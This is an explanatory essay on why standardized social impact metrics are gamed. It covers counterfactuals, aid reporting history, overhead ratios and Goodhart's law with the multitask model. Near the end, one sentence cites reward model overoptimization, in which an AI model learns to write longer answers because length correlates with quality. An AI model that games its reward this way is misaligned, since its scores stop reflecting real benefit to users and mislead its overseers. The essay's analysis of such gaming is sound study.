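# Why standardized social impact metrics get gamed, and what that teaches about measuring the benefit of AI

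## Outputs, outcomes and impact

Social impact measurement estimates how far an organisation's work improves people's lives. Aid agencies, charities and government departments use it to account for their spending. Impact investors, who seek a social or environmental benefit as well as a financial return, use it to choose what to fund. Most of them rely on indicators, such as the number of patients treated, pupils enrolled or people placed in jobs. An indicator can rise without a matching gain in people's lives, and it tends to do so once money or reputation depends on it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Companies that deploy artificial intelligence now publish similar numbers as evidence that their systems do good. Judging such claims requires a few terms, most of them borrowed from the evaluation of foreign aid and public programmes.

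### The results chain

Evaluators usually describe a programme as a results chain that runs from inputs and activities through outputs and outcomes to impact. For example, a hypothetical charity spends $1 million on instructors and classrooms, its inputs, to train unemployed people for jobs. Its activity is teaching, and its output, the thing it directly delivers, is 1,000 people trained by the end of the year. A year later, 600 of them are in work. This is an outcome, a change in people's lives after the programme. Impact is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the programme. If 550 of the 600 would have found work anyway, and the course kept nobody out of a job they would otherwise have had, the impact is 600 − 550 = 50 people in work.

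The charity has much more control over its outputs than over its outcomes or impact. The World Bank handbook *Impact evaluation in practice* describes outputs as "directly under the control of the implementing agency", while outcomes depend on what people then do with them. The charity can ensure that 1,000 people sit through a course, but it cannot make employers hire them. Outputs are also easier to count, because the enrolment list already exists. Measuring outcomes requires tracing people a year later, and measuring impact requires estimating what would have happened to them without the course, which nobody observed.

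The charity can truthfully report that it trained 1,000 people for $1,000 each, that 600 of its trainees are in work, at about $1,670 each, or that 50 people have jobs because of the programme, at $20,000 each. Even $20,000 may be a fair price for a job that lasts ten years. But a donor who sees only the first figure will probably think quite differently about next year's grant from a donor who sees only the last.

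The word "impact" causes its own confusion, because many aid organisations use it for a change that comes late in the chain. In a farming project described in INTRAC's *Outcomes Outputs and Impact* (2024), the outputs are seeds distributed and people trained, the outcomes are crops planted, harvested and sold, and the impact is a better standard of living in the long term. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that sets reporting rules for foreign aid. Its *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) similarly defines impacts as the ultimate or longer-term changes that result from a programme. The phrase "result from" implies causation, but the definition emphasises how large or lasting the change is, and an organisation can easily label a long-term change "impact" without checking what caused it.

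Looser uses of "impact" are also common. In FutureWorks' *WIOA Impact Report*, a one-page summary of American job-training data, the heading "Economic Impact" covers the total estimated annual earnings of everyone in work after leaving the programme. By that method, the invented charity could claim the wages of all 600 people, including the 550 who did not need its help to find work.

### What would have happened anyway

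What would have happened without the programme is called the counterfactual. In the invented example it is simply given: 550 people in work. A real charity has no way to look it up. The World Bank handbook writes the problem as a formula:

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

Here Y is the outcome, P = 1 means that a person took part in the programme, P = 0 means that the same person, at the same point in time, did not, and α is the impact. For someone who took the course, an evaluator can measure the first term but never the second. The *Handbook on Impact Evaluation* accordingly treats impact evaluation as a problem of missing data. Every method of measuring impact is a way of filling in the missing term with an estimate, or baseline. (The OECD uses "baseline" for the conditions before a programme starts, which is a good estimate of the counterfactual only if nothing would have changed by itself.)

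A before-and-after comparison makes that assumption. All 1,000 trainees were out of work when they enrolled, so the baseline is zero and the estimated impact is 600, twelve times the true figure. The error is large because unemployed people often find jobs anyway, and employment in a group that starts with no jobs can only rise. The method can also underestimate impact. In a hypothetical example from the World Bank handbook, a scheme lends farmers money for fertilizer, and rice yields then rise from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare. If a drought struck in the year of the loans, yields would otherwise have fallen, so the scheme added more than 100 kilograms. If the weather improved, it added less. The method is least misleading where the outcome seldom changes by itself.

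An evaluator can control for outside conditions with a comparison group, using the outcomes of people who did not take part as the baseline. Suppose 1,000 other unemployed people in the same town never signed up for the course, and 400 of them are in work a year later. Both groups lived through the same year in the same labour market, so a boom or a slump no longer distorts the result. The estimated impact falls from 600 to 200, which is still four times the true figure. People who sign up for a course are often keener to work, or better organised, than people who don't, and would have done better anyway. Evaluators call this selection bias. The bias would run the other way if the job centre sent its hardest cases to the charity, and a useful course could then look harmful.

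The World Bank handbook sets three conditions for a valid comparison group. The two groups must be the same on average without the programme, respond to it in the same way, and be equally exposed to other schemes during the same period. An evaluator can partly meet the first condition by choosing non-participants of the same age, schooling and work history, but cannot match people on unrecorded traits, most obviously determination.

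A randomized trial assigns places by lottery to deal with differences in motivation. If 2,000 people apply for 1,000 places, the winners and losers are equally motivated, apart from chance differences. The losers' employment rate therefore estimates what the winners' rate would have been without the program. If 600 winners and 550 losers are in work, the estimated impact is 50 people, which is correct.

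Trials have errors too, partly because of chance. Even with 1,000 people in each group, a standard 95 percent confidence interval around that estimate of 50 runs from about 7 to about 93. With 500 in each group, the interval would include zero, and the charity could not tell a modest success from no effect. A trial also understates the programme's effect if the losers find an equivalent course elsewhere, and overstates it if the winners take jobs that the losers would have had.

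In *Impacts of Training and Intensive Services*, Schochet and McConnell describe a large trial of this kind in American job training. Evaluators picked 28 local areas at random and then randomly assigned over 34,000 job seekers there to one of three groups. One group could receive only core services, the most basic tier, another could also receive intensive services, and the third could receive everything, including training. In *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015) estimate that intensive services raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over the follow-up period, or 7 to 20 percent.

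That is good evidence that the help worked, and far better than any count of people served. Still, the top of the range is more than twice the bottom because different sources of earnings data gave different answers, so even a trial depends on how well someone measures the outcome. Every group in the trial received some help, and the baseline was the group that received core services. The dollar figures therefore measure the value of adding one tier of help to another, not the value of the whole system. People in every group could also look for training outside the programme, which is partly why Mathematica (2018), the research firm that led the trial, tracked enrolment in training "funded by any source". The study began in 2008 and the final report came out ten years later, by which time Congress had replaced the law that governed the programmes. Few charities could wait that long for results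 or find 34,000 applicants for a trial.

### Indicators and standardized metrics

Most organisations therefore report indicators, which are numbers chosen to stand for goals that are harder to observe. The OECD glossary describes an indicator as "always approximate only" and in need of interpretation even when it is measured accurately. In job training, for example, American states report to the federal government on six indicators, including the shares of people in work in the second and fourth quarters after leaving a programme. The U.S. Department of Labor's *WIOA Titles I and III National Performance Summary*, which covers July 2024 to June 2025, shows that the indicator for measurable gains in skills kept rising. The department attributes the rise to "improved data collection and reporting", so it is not evidence that participants learned more.

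An output can be a good enough approximation of an outcome. Mexico's Piso Firme programme gave poor households cement to cover their dirt floors, and the number of floors laid is an output. But dirt floors harbour parasites that make small children ill, so the link between the floor and the child's health is well understood. *IRIS+ Core Metrics Sets* (McCarthy, Emme and Glasgow, 2019), a guide to a catalogue of metrics for impact investors, allows an output to stand in for an outcome where evidence supports the link. Its example is the number of patients screened, which stands in for better access to health information. How far a reader should trust such a figure depends on that evidence, which seldom accompanies the figure.

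A standardized metric is an indicator with one fixed definition that many organisations share. Funders have sound reasons to want such metrics. If one charity counts a person as "trained" after an afternoon and another after six months, nobody can compare their figures, and each charity can pick the definition that flatters it. Shared definitions also let a funder add up results across a hundred grants, and they spare charities from preparing a different report for every donor. They also help governments account to taxpayers for public spending. Hardly any taxpayer will read a hundred separate evaluations, but people can read a table of common figures and ask questions about it, even if the table is crude.

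The drawback of standardized counts is that they treat unlike things as the same unit. The Department of Labor's total of over 2.7 million participants covers four programmes, one of which is a general employment service. The programme for adults, with 250,160 participants, makes up less than a tenth of the total. Someone who finished a long course and someone who had help with a job search each add one. Similarly, a count of jobs does not distinguish a secure post from a few badly paid hours a week. The Global Impact Investing Network, which manages the IRIS+ catalogue, acknowledges in *IRIS+ and the Five Dimensions of Impact* (2019) that a job count can measure support for decent jobs only alongside other metrics, such as those on wages, benefits and safety. Funders usually lose that context when they add job counts together.

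Standardized outcome metrics can also distort comparisons between charities, which is easier to miss. Suppose another charity trains 1,000 people who have been out of work for years. A year later 300 of them have jobs, and 150 of those would have found one anyway. This charity's employment rate is 30 percent, half the first charity's 60, but its impact is three times as large, 150 people against 50. A funder who ranks the two by employment rate will back the wrong one, even though all the figures are correct.

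Stricter checks on the figures would not solve this problem. Verification is an independent check that a reported result is real. A verifier might phone a sample of the 600 people the first charity lists as employed, or look for them in tax records, which would catch a charity that had invented them. (In the federal system, the states certify their own results, so the assurance is formal but not independent.) Even a perfect check would confirm only that 600 people have jobs and would provide no information about the 550.

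Standards rarely require organisations to subtract the counterfactual. The GIIN said in 2019 that its metrics did not cover what would have happened anyway, "with very few exceptions". A reader therefore has only the 1,000 or the 600 for the job-training charity, and much the same is true of most organisations that report their social impact. This raises the question of when a reported number is good evidence that people are better off.

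## How aid and philanthropy came to report what can be counted

Most of the figures that aid agencies and charities publish measure outputs, although few of their staff think outputs are the point. This is partly because of who reads the figures. The people an aid agency serves live abroad and cannot vote in the donor country, while the legislators who set its budget each year rarely see a project and depend on reports. An agency that needs to show them something by next spring can count what it delivered, but changes in people's lives may take years to appear. The tools that agencies adopted to demonstrate results have mostly strengthened this tendency to report outputs.

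### The logical framework

In the 1960s USAID, the American government's aid agency, had trouble judging its own projects. *Accounting for State Intervention* (Krause, 2010) traces the trouble to vague plans. Project documents listed several objectives without connecting them to the planned work, and staff could not fairly be held responsible for results that depended on events outside their control. Evaluators had no clear targets, so they used their own ideas of a good project, and staff came to see them as adversaries. In 1969 the agency commissioned a consultancy, Practical Concepts, to find a remedy.

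The consultants devised the logical framework, or "logframe", a table of four rows and four columns that planners fill in before a project starts. The rows go up from activities through outputs and purposes to an overall goal, much like a results chain. For each row, planners state what they intend, an indicator, the evidence that will verify it, and the outside conditions that success depends on. The row below concerns sanitation in a refugee camp. Its objective and assumptions follow an Oxfam plan that Krause discusses, but its indicator and evidence are invented for illustration.

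| Objective | Indicator | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees have access to appropriate sanitary facilities | One working latrine for every 20 people by the third month | Monthly count by camp staff | Border guards improve security; the government lets aid staff in; refugees stay in the camp |

This row is useful to almost everyone involved. The camp manager knows what to build and by when. A funder can see in the second month that the work is late, and can compare the cost with that of similar projects elsewhere. Oxfam's plan, which also covered wells and hygiene training, came to €578,974. The goal at the top of the table is better health, but a health indicator, such as cases of diarrhoea, would also depend on food, on clinics that other agencies run and on new arrivals, so a manager whose next contract depends on the table will naturally focus on the latrines.

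The assumptions column protects staff from blame for events they can't control, such as a government closing the camp. But planners can also use it for the weakest step in their argument. If they list "refugees use the latrines" as an assumption, nobody has to measure latrine use.

According to *Measuring results*, a book chapter on the history of aid evaluation, 35 other aid agencies and charities adopted the table within a few years.

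### Results-based management

Results-based management is the practice of setting measurable targets and using them to steer money and staff. Governments borrowed much of it from business, and in 1993 the United States wrote it into law for all federal agencies. USAID was especially vulnerable because the State Department wanted to absorb it and some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. Its head at the time, Brian Atwood, hoped good numbers would save it. According to *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (Natsios, 2010), USAID went further than the law required and set quantitative indicators even for work they did not suit. Atwood later complained that auditors expected new goals every six months for projects that might need five to ten years.

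Most outcomes can't be measured by a short deadline. Natsios, who ran USAID in the early 2000s, describes an argument over how to measure progress on schools in Afghanistan. The Defense Department wanted to count school buildings. USAID preferred to count the children enrolled, the proportion who were girls, and the trained teachers who were paid and turned up. Schools that the military built quickly often had no teachers, and people used the buildings for other things. Natsios admits that even USAID's indicators did not measure whether the children were learning. Meanwhile, officials in Washington met monthly to discuss how fast each agency was spending its Iraq and Afghanistan money, a measure of inputs.

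Britain followed a similar course. *The politics of the results agenda in DFID* (Valters and Whitty, 2017) draws on interviews with more than 60 people about the Department for International Development, then the country's aid ministry. From 2007 the department's budget kept growing while the financial crisis squeezed other departments, and ministers wanted firmer evidence that the money was well spent. Civil servants changed project reviews to check whether a project had delivered its planned outputs, rather than whether it was on track to reach its outcome. After 2010 a new minister, Andrew Mitchell, had country offices bid for funds with the results they expected to achieve, which gave them good reason to offer results they were sure they could deliver. Valters and Whitty still credit this "results agenda" with making the department more focused on what it could achieve, and they consider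 the worries about weak project accountability legitimate.

Impact investors didn't answer to a legislature, but they also wanted figures they could compare. In 2019 the Global Impact Investing Network relaunched its catalogue of metrics as IRIS+, with short core sets for particular goals. A company can fill in many of the entries, such as clients served or products sold, from its own records. This makes reporting cheap enough for small firms, but it also favours measuring outputs over outcomes.

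### The overhead ratio

Individual donors to charity have even less to go on than legislators. In the United States they have tax returns, on which charities divide their spending between programmes, management and fundraising. Donors can use these to calculate the overhead ratio, the share of spending that goes on administration and fundraising. In the early 2000s the website Charity Navigator began to award stars to thousands of charities, based largely on such financial ratios. The ratio can identify a charity that spends most of its donations on raising more donations. Otherwise it shows only how a charity divides its spending. If the job-training charity dismissed the employee who phones trainees a year later to check whether they have jobs, its ratio would improve, even though it could no longer track its results.

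Charities soon learned to report the low overheads that donors wanted to see. Researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University reported in 2004 that more than a third of charities with at least $50,000 in donations had declared no fundraising costs, and about one in eight no management costs. Volunteers may explain some of the zeros, but hardly all. In *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle* (2009), Ann Goggins Gregory and Don Howard described how donors come to expect low overheads from these implausibly low figures, and how charities then cut or hide spending on computers, training and accounts to meet that expectation. In 2013 the heads of Charity Navigator and two similar organisations published an open letter asking donors to stop judging charities by their overhead ratio alone.

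### Natsios's argument and the HIV programme

Natsios drew a general rule from the experience of USAID that the more easily and precisely a programme can be measured, the less it transforms a country. In his view, aid should leave behind institutions, such as a health ministry or a court system, that keep working once the money stops. Delivering goods is a lesser task, but it is the one an agency controls. A charity can vaccinate a district's children and count them the same week, but a ministry improves only if its own leaders cooperate, and nobody can tell whether the improvement will last until the donor has left. Natsios adds that auditors, the White House budget office and congressional committees, which he collectively calls the "counter-bureaucracy", demand numbers at least once a year, so money moves toward deliveries.

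Aid budgets did shift toward work that is easier to count. Health rose from about 6 percent of American foreign aid in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. Programmes for good government and the rule of law received 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. But Natsios also gives a reason that has little to do with measurement. Farm lobbies and environmental groups oppose aid to agriculture, while no lobby opposes fighting disease. The AIDS epidemic would probably have attracted money under any reporting system.

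The premise that institutions resist measurement is weaker, and some of Natsios's own examples count against it. A study of 20 years of USAID's democracy programmes found gains on standard indexes of democracy, some of them after the funding had ended. Staff at a network of Afghan health clinics warned in 2001 that results would take six or seven years, and by 2008 the death rate of children under five had fallen by 26 percent. This before-and-after comparison does not establish the clinics' impact, but in both cases people measured something that mattered, several years later. The narrower claim that annual reporting penalises programmes that work slowly still holds, and it is a serious one.

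Natsios's main test case is PEPFAR, the American HIV programme that President George W. Bush proposed in 2003, with $15 billion over five years and a target of treating at least 2 million people. Its managers ran it from Washington, using a standard design in every country. They counted each person who came to a clinic for antiretroviral drugs, which overstated the number in treatment because many never came back. Field staff complained that filling in forms took virtually all their time. Except in South Africa, little money went into local institutions in the first five years, and contractors and charities mostly worked around health ministries. Natsios concludes that PEPFAR was a great success as disaster relief, but that HIV, unlike a disaster, requires lifelong treatment.

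PEPFAR fits the argument about speed, control and neglected ministries. Calling it one of the "least transformational" programmes is harder to defend, unless the word refers only to institutions. Antiretroviral drugs keep people alive, so an accurate count of patients in treatment is a close stand-in for an outcome, as the number of cement floors was in Mexico. A 2009 study by Eran Bendavid and Jayanta Bhattacharya compared 12 African countries in the programme with 29 outside it and estimated that PEPFAR had prevented about 1.2 million deaths by 2007. But the worry about dependence was sound. When the American government froze most foreign aid in January 2025, HIV clinics in several countries closed or cut their services within weeks. PEPFAR's patient counts were good evidence that people were benefiting, but not that the benefit would outlast the funding.

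### Targets for institutions

Donors can set measurable targets for institutions too. In *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, Buch, Buntaine and Parks (2015) studied which ones donors choose. They collected 826 targets from 250 World Bank environmental projects completed between 2003 and 2009 and sorted them into three types. "Form" targets measure whether an office, law or policy exists, "action" targets measure whether an agency did something, and "function" targets measure whether a problem got smaller. Form and action targets are outputs, and function targets are close to outcomes.

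| Type | Example | Number | Reached by project's end | Still in place in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Ghana's environment agency has offices in all ten regions | 285 | 76% | 97% |
| Action | Argentina regularly updates its inventory of forests | 161 | 77% | 95% |
| Function | Share of water unaccounted for by Senegal's water company | 380 | 70% | 59% |

The percentages cover only targets with data, which in the last column are 347 of the 826. The pattern is unsurprising, since an office usually lasts, whereas a water company can start leaking again. Both sides negotiating the targets gain from easy ones, because World Bank staff advance by getting loans approved, and governments that depend on the Bank's cheapest loans need a record of success to qualify for more.

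Buch and colleagues found that projects financed with those cheapest loans, which go to the poorest countries, were about 20 percent less likely to have a function target. The countries that most needed working institutions thus tended to choose the targets that tested their institutions least. Because a poor country may need to create an environment ministry before it can improve one, the researchers accounted for whether each country had a ministry and how long it had existed, and the estimate barely changed. This check is incomplete, because many targets concerned smaller things, such as a laboratory, that a country might also reasonably build first. Still, 46 percent of all targets were function targets. Buch and colleagues reject the conclusion that the results agenda is misguided, and want donors to measure what institutions do.

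### Honig's study of nine agencies

Easy targets need not make the work itself worse, but Honig (2019) argues in *When Reporting Undermines Performance* that political pressure to report results does make it worse in some places, because managers respond by controlling field staff more tightly. For example, a local officer whose agency trains young people with the help of a country's youth minister might sense that the minister is about to lose the job. It would be sensible to start involving career civil servants, who will still be there next year. But headquarters cannot verify the officer's hunch, and an officer who must follow the plan and meet its targets has little reason to act on it. Where conditions are stable, the plan is more likely to be right, so tight control does less harm.

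Honig compiled success ratings for over 9,000 projects that nine agencies ran in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. (The fuller database behind the work holds more than 14,000.) Each agency received an autonomy score between 0 and 1, based on surveys of donors and recipient countries. Agencies scored higher if, for instance, their funding was predictable and they used the recipient government's own accounting and purchasing systems. An index of state fragility from 0 to 25 stood in for unpredictability. Because one agency's "4 out of 6" may be another's "3", Honig compared each agency's projects only with its other projects. In the basic model, one more point of fragility changes a project's expected rating by

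−0.170 + 0.205 × autonomy

Each additional point on the index is associated with a project rating about 0.055 lower for the most constrained agency in the sample, which scores 0.56, and about 0.006 lower for the least constrained, which scores 0.80. Nigeria and Armenia were ten points apart on the index in 2014, so the constrained agency's projects should rate more than half a point lower in Nigeria than in Armenia, and the freer agency's only about 0.06 lower. Reporting pressure would therefore do most harm in fragile countries. The method cannot show which agency does better overall, and Honig accepts that tight control may be the better strategy in predictable places.

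The autonomy score, however, reflects political constraint broadly and does not count indicators or reports, and the case against reporting in particular rests mainly on Honig's interviews. In South Africa, both USAID and its British counterpart tried to improve the finances and services of local government. USAID, which by 2016 had about 200 standard indicators, paid for training sessions and tracked attendance, or what one interviewee called "bums on seats". The British department placed advisers in municipal offices for two or three years and let them help set their own goals. People involved in the projects generally thought the advisers had achieved more, though the British project was not an overwhelming success either. The nine agencies in the statistical analysis do not include USAID or any of the ten least autonomous agencies that Honig scored, so the interviews and the statistics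 support each other less directly than they might appear.

### Who rates the projects

A more basic weakness is that the agencies supplied the success ratings themselves. Honig's method corrects for an agency that is equally generous in all its ratings. It would fail if freer agencies rated more generously in fragile countries than elsewhere, since their steady ratings there would then reflect leniency. When Honig controlled for whether project staff, an internal evaluation office or an outside contractor did the rating, the result hardly changed.

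*The impact of independent review on assessments of aid project effectiveness* (Wood and Howes, 2024) shows how generously managers can rate their own projects. Managers in the Australian aid programme rate their projects from 1 to 6, and until 2019 only colleagues reviewed the ratings. That year, outside consultants began reviewing the ratings of completed projects and could change them. Ratings of ongoing projects were still reviewed in-house and served as a comparison group. The scores of completed projects fell by 0.42 to 0.45 points relative to those of ongoing projects, a large drop given that the middle half of projects lie within a single point. The pandemic and a rewording of the forms may have contributed to the gap in later years, but it opened in 2019, before either.

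The fall was also uneven. Papua New Guinea, a hard place to work and the largest recipient of Australian aid, ranked near the middle of recipient countries under internal review and fourth from the bottom under outside review. This kind of variation could bias Honig's analysis, although evidence from one donor can't show in which direction. Honig has underestimated the harm of constraint if constrained agencies overrate their work in difficult countries more than freer agencies do, and overestimated it if freer agencies overrate theirs more.

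The Australian case is encouraging because a modest change in procedure produced more believable figures. Wood and Howes suspect that low stakes helped. In 2020 the foreign ministry gave the scores less prominence in its public reports and set no target for the share of successful projects, which may have made it safer to let the scores drop.

### Why the counting continues

Defenders of results reporting have a good reply to Natsios and Honig: results could replace worse forms of control. Owen Barder, a development economist and former British aid official, has argued along these lines. A donor that can verify a result has less need to approve every plan and audit every purchase. On this principle, the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, has promoted "cash on delivery" aid, in which a donor pays for measured outcomes. Buch and colleagues also see promise in paying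 for performance, provided that the measures are sound. At USAID, by Natsios's account, targets came on top of the existing rules instead of replacing them.

In the Center for Global Development's *Managing Better* (2020), Honig stands by his diagnosis but says he was wrong to think that evidence of the problem would lead to reform. Staff and managers already knew about the problem, and so, surprisingly often, did the politicians and board members above them. One World Bank executive director told him that setting targets did not produce the desired results but was the only way to move the institution at all. Honig now recommends keeping tight control over tasks such as building a road, and trusting field staff more with tasks such as building a justice system. He concedes that some staff will abuse that trust.

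## Why a known indicator stops tracking its goal

Central bankers ran into a similar problem in the early 1970s. To control inflation, which responds slowly to policy and is affected by much else, several of them began to use the amount of money in the economy as a guide. Each picked the definition of money that had moved most steadily with national income. The economist Charles Goodhart had helped estimate that relationship at the Bank of England, which relied on it in 1971 when it dropped its direct limits on lending. Banks then competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back in a bank. Those deposits counted as money, though nobody was spending them. Goodhart recalls in his memoir, *Whither Now?*, that the relationship broke down within a couple of years.

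Goodhart noticed that the definition of money that failed worst in each country was almost always the one its central bank had chosen. An oil shock and a property crash could have upset any statistic in this period, but in Britain a narrower definition, which the Bank of England had not preferred, stayed stable. He made the point in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper as the first reference to what became known as Goodhart's law. The law originally held that a pattern in past statistics will tend to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

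Most people know Goodhart's law in a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities. Her wording is catchier and stronger than Goodhart's, since he claimed only a tendency. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes his remark as a throwaway line that rested on "some limited empirical observation".

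The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes his version as arguably the earlier of the two. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the use of the share of crimes solved to judge police departments. Some officers left complaints unrecorded, which made the figure inaccurate. The practice also made sentencing less just, because some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including ones they had not committed.

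### Error, distortion, easy cases and falsification

An indicator can mislead for several reasons, and these can call for different remedies. If a charity reports that 600 of its 1,000 trainees are in work, some of the 600 may have been counted by honest mistake, because a staff member ticked the wrong box or a trainee counted one day's work as a job. Such mistakes happen whether or not anyone has set a target, and they roughly cancel out if nobody gains from them.

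Distortion happens when people report accurate figures but shift their effort toward what is measured. If a funder counts how many trainees have jobs three months after a course, staff may spend less time teaching a trade and more time rehearsing interviews.

The charity can also admit applicants who would soon find work anyway, which economists call cream skimming. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a 1982 American law, the federal government judged training providers by their trainees' later employment and earnings, without subtracting what those people would have earned otherwise. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (1993) warned that providers might therefore replace people who were harder to train with people who were easier to place. A charity can go further and falsify its results by inventing jobs or trainees. Both practices are gaming,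 because they raise the indicator without advancing its goal.

Verification catches falsification and many honest errors, but an evaluator needs a good comparison group to tell whether a program selected easy cases. Even a randomized trial would miss distortion if it measured employment only at three months, when the interview practice looks like a success. An evaluator has to measure more of the goal to detect distortion.

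*The Performance of Performance Standards*, which studied the same American programme, found that cream skimming, which gets much of the attention, caused only small gains or losses in efficiency. (Efficiency here concerns the total benefit, so shutting out the neediest applicants may be unfair even if the total barely changes.) It also found that the short-run measures the government used had a weak, and sometimes perverse, relationship with long-run impact. A government that rewarded the best scores would therefore sometimes have rewarded the less useful centres, even if their records were honest.

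### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when only some of them can be measured. In their opening example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores neglects to teach curiosity and clear writing. George Baker later used a simple version of the model to study what makes a good performance measure, and Gibbons (2001) sets out the algebra in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*.

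Suppose a charity divides its effort between two tasks, in amounts a₁ and a₂. A unit of effort on each task adds f₁ or f₂ to the true value of the work, and g₁ or g₂ to the indicator. Writing each pair as a vector, the true value V and the indicator P are

V = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

P = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

The funder cannot observe V or the charity's effort, so it pays a fixed sum plus an amount b for each point of P. Effort costs the charity ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before. In the simplest case, the charity cares only about money.

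The charity will add effort to the first task until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at a₁ = bg₁. Likewise a₂ = bg₂, so a = bg. The pay rate b determines how hard the charity works, but g alone determines how it divides its effort, so the true values in f don't affect its choices.

The surplus is the true value minus the cost of the effort. Payments drop out, because they only move money from the funder to the charity. Substituting a = bg gives a surplus of

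b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

where |g| is the length of the vector g. This is largest at b* = (f·g)/|g|², where it equals (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the funder could observe and direct the effort itself, it would choose a = f, and the surplus would be ½|f|². Dividing one by the other gives the largest share of the ideal surplus that the indicator can deliver:

(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between f and g. If they point the same way, the indicator rewards the tasks in proportion to their worth, and the funder can capture the whole surplus. If they are at right angles, no pay rate advances the goal.

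The charity's first task might be helping trainees search for jobs and its second teaching them a trade. The indicator is the number of trainees in work after three months. A unit of job-search help adds 1 to both the true value and the indicator. A unit of trade teaching adds 3 to the true value but nothing to the indicator, because the benefit comes later. So f = (1, 3) and g = (1, 0). The ideal effort is (1, 3), which creates a value of 10 at a cost of 5, for a surplus of 5. Under the best contract, with b = 1, the effort is (1, 0), the value is 1 and the cost is ½. The surplus is ½, or 10% of the ideal, even though the charity has done nothing dishonest. If the funder doubles the rate, the charity provides twice as much job-search help at four times the cost, and the surplus falls to zero.

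The model can also include a third task, inventing job records. This adds nothing to the true value but raises the indicator as much as real help does, so f = (1, 3, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). The best rate falls to ½, and the surplus falls to ¼, which is 5% of the ideal. If the funder doesn't suspect falsification and keeps paying at a rate of 1, it gets real help worth 1 for effort that costs 1, so the surplus is zero, while the indicator doubles to 2.

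Perfect verification would remove the third task, but it would bring the surplus back up only from 5% to 10%. If the funder instead found a rough way to measure trade skills and gave them the same weight as job placements, with no falsification, then g = (1, 1). The weights would still be wrong, since trade skills matter three times as much, but cos²θ would rise to 16/20, or 80%. The exact figures depend on the invented numbers, but measuring a large neglected task roughly can be worth far more than measuring a small one precisely.

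Gibbons stresses Baker's finding that a high correlation with the goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good performance measure. In a boom, for example, more trainees find work within three months and more are earning well five years later, so the two figures rise together. But paying for the three-month figure gives charities no reason to teach a trade. A past correlation is therefore weak support for using an output in place of an outcome. The funder needs evidence that what charities will do to raise the output also improves the outcome. In *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, Courty and Marschke test for this problem by comparing estimates of how closely a measure tracks the goal before and after an organisation adopts it. They found evidence consistent with distortion in data from a public-sector organisation.

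### The selection effect

An indicator can also overstate results when nobody responds to it at all. Suppose a funder compares many charities, whose true value averages 10 on some scale. Each charity's report equals its true value plus random error, such as the luck of a small sample. The errors average zero and vary as much as the true values do, and both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. One charity reports 30. It may be outstanding, or it may be fairly good and lucky. Since true values and errors vary equally, the best estimate attributes half of the gap to each:

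10 + ½ × (30 − 10) = 20

The funder that picks this charity should expect 20 next year, and may wrongly conclude from the drop that the staff have become lazy or were cheating before. The effect is strongest at the top of a league table, where funders tend to look.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in designing artificial agents, treats this as the easiest part of Goodhart's law to overcome, because a statistician can correct for it by shrinking each report toward the average. The correction can change the ranking as well as the numbers. Suppose the average is 10 and a tiny charity's errors have three times the variance of the true values, so that only a quarter of its gap above the average counts. If it reports 34, the best estimate is 16. If a larger charity's errors have the same variance as the true values, half of its gap counts, so a report of 26 gives a best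 estimate of 18 and makes it the better choice.

But the correction depends on how the errors are distributed. By the same formula, a report of 300 implies a true value of 155, but a sensible reader would suspect a misplaced zero. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. If they are common enough, a funder that keeps pursuing higher scores gains nothing, and in some cases does harm. An unusually high report is therefore worth checking individually before anyone applies a formula to it.

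### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which an indicator and its goal come apart into four variants. The job-training examples are invented.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest errors | A charity reports 30 and is worth 20 |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the usual range fails at extreme values | Fairly low overheads suggest thrift, but a charity with almost none cannot afford to trace its trainees |
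| Causal | The funder changes the indicator without changing what made it informative | Well-run charities keep good databases, so the funder buys every charity a database |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own respond to the indicator | The charity stops teaching a trade, admits easy cases or invents jobs |

The selection effect is the regressional variant. The multitask model falls under the adversarial variant, although the staff it describes are honestly doing what the funder pays for. Manheim and Garrabrant also call such responses to incentives "cobra effects", after a probably legendary reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The causal variant needs no opponent and can occur in machines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI model that learns to write longer answers because length happens to correlate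 with quality.

The categories overlap in practice, but they help in choosing a remedy. Shrinking reported results toward the average corrects for lucky errors, and a small trial of the databases would show that they do not improve a badly run charity. A minimum for overhead spending would help with the extremal case if someone knows where the usual relationship ends. *Embedded Agency* notes that this is hard to anticipate because the change is sudden. None of these remedies removes the charity's incentive to chase the indicator, so the adversarial variant remains even when the statistics are excellent.

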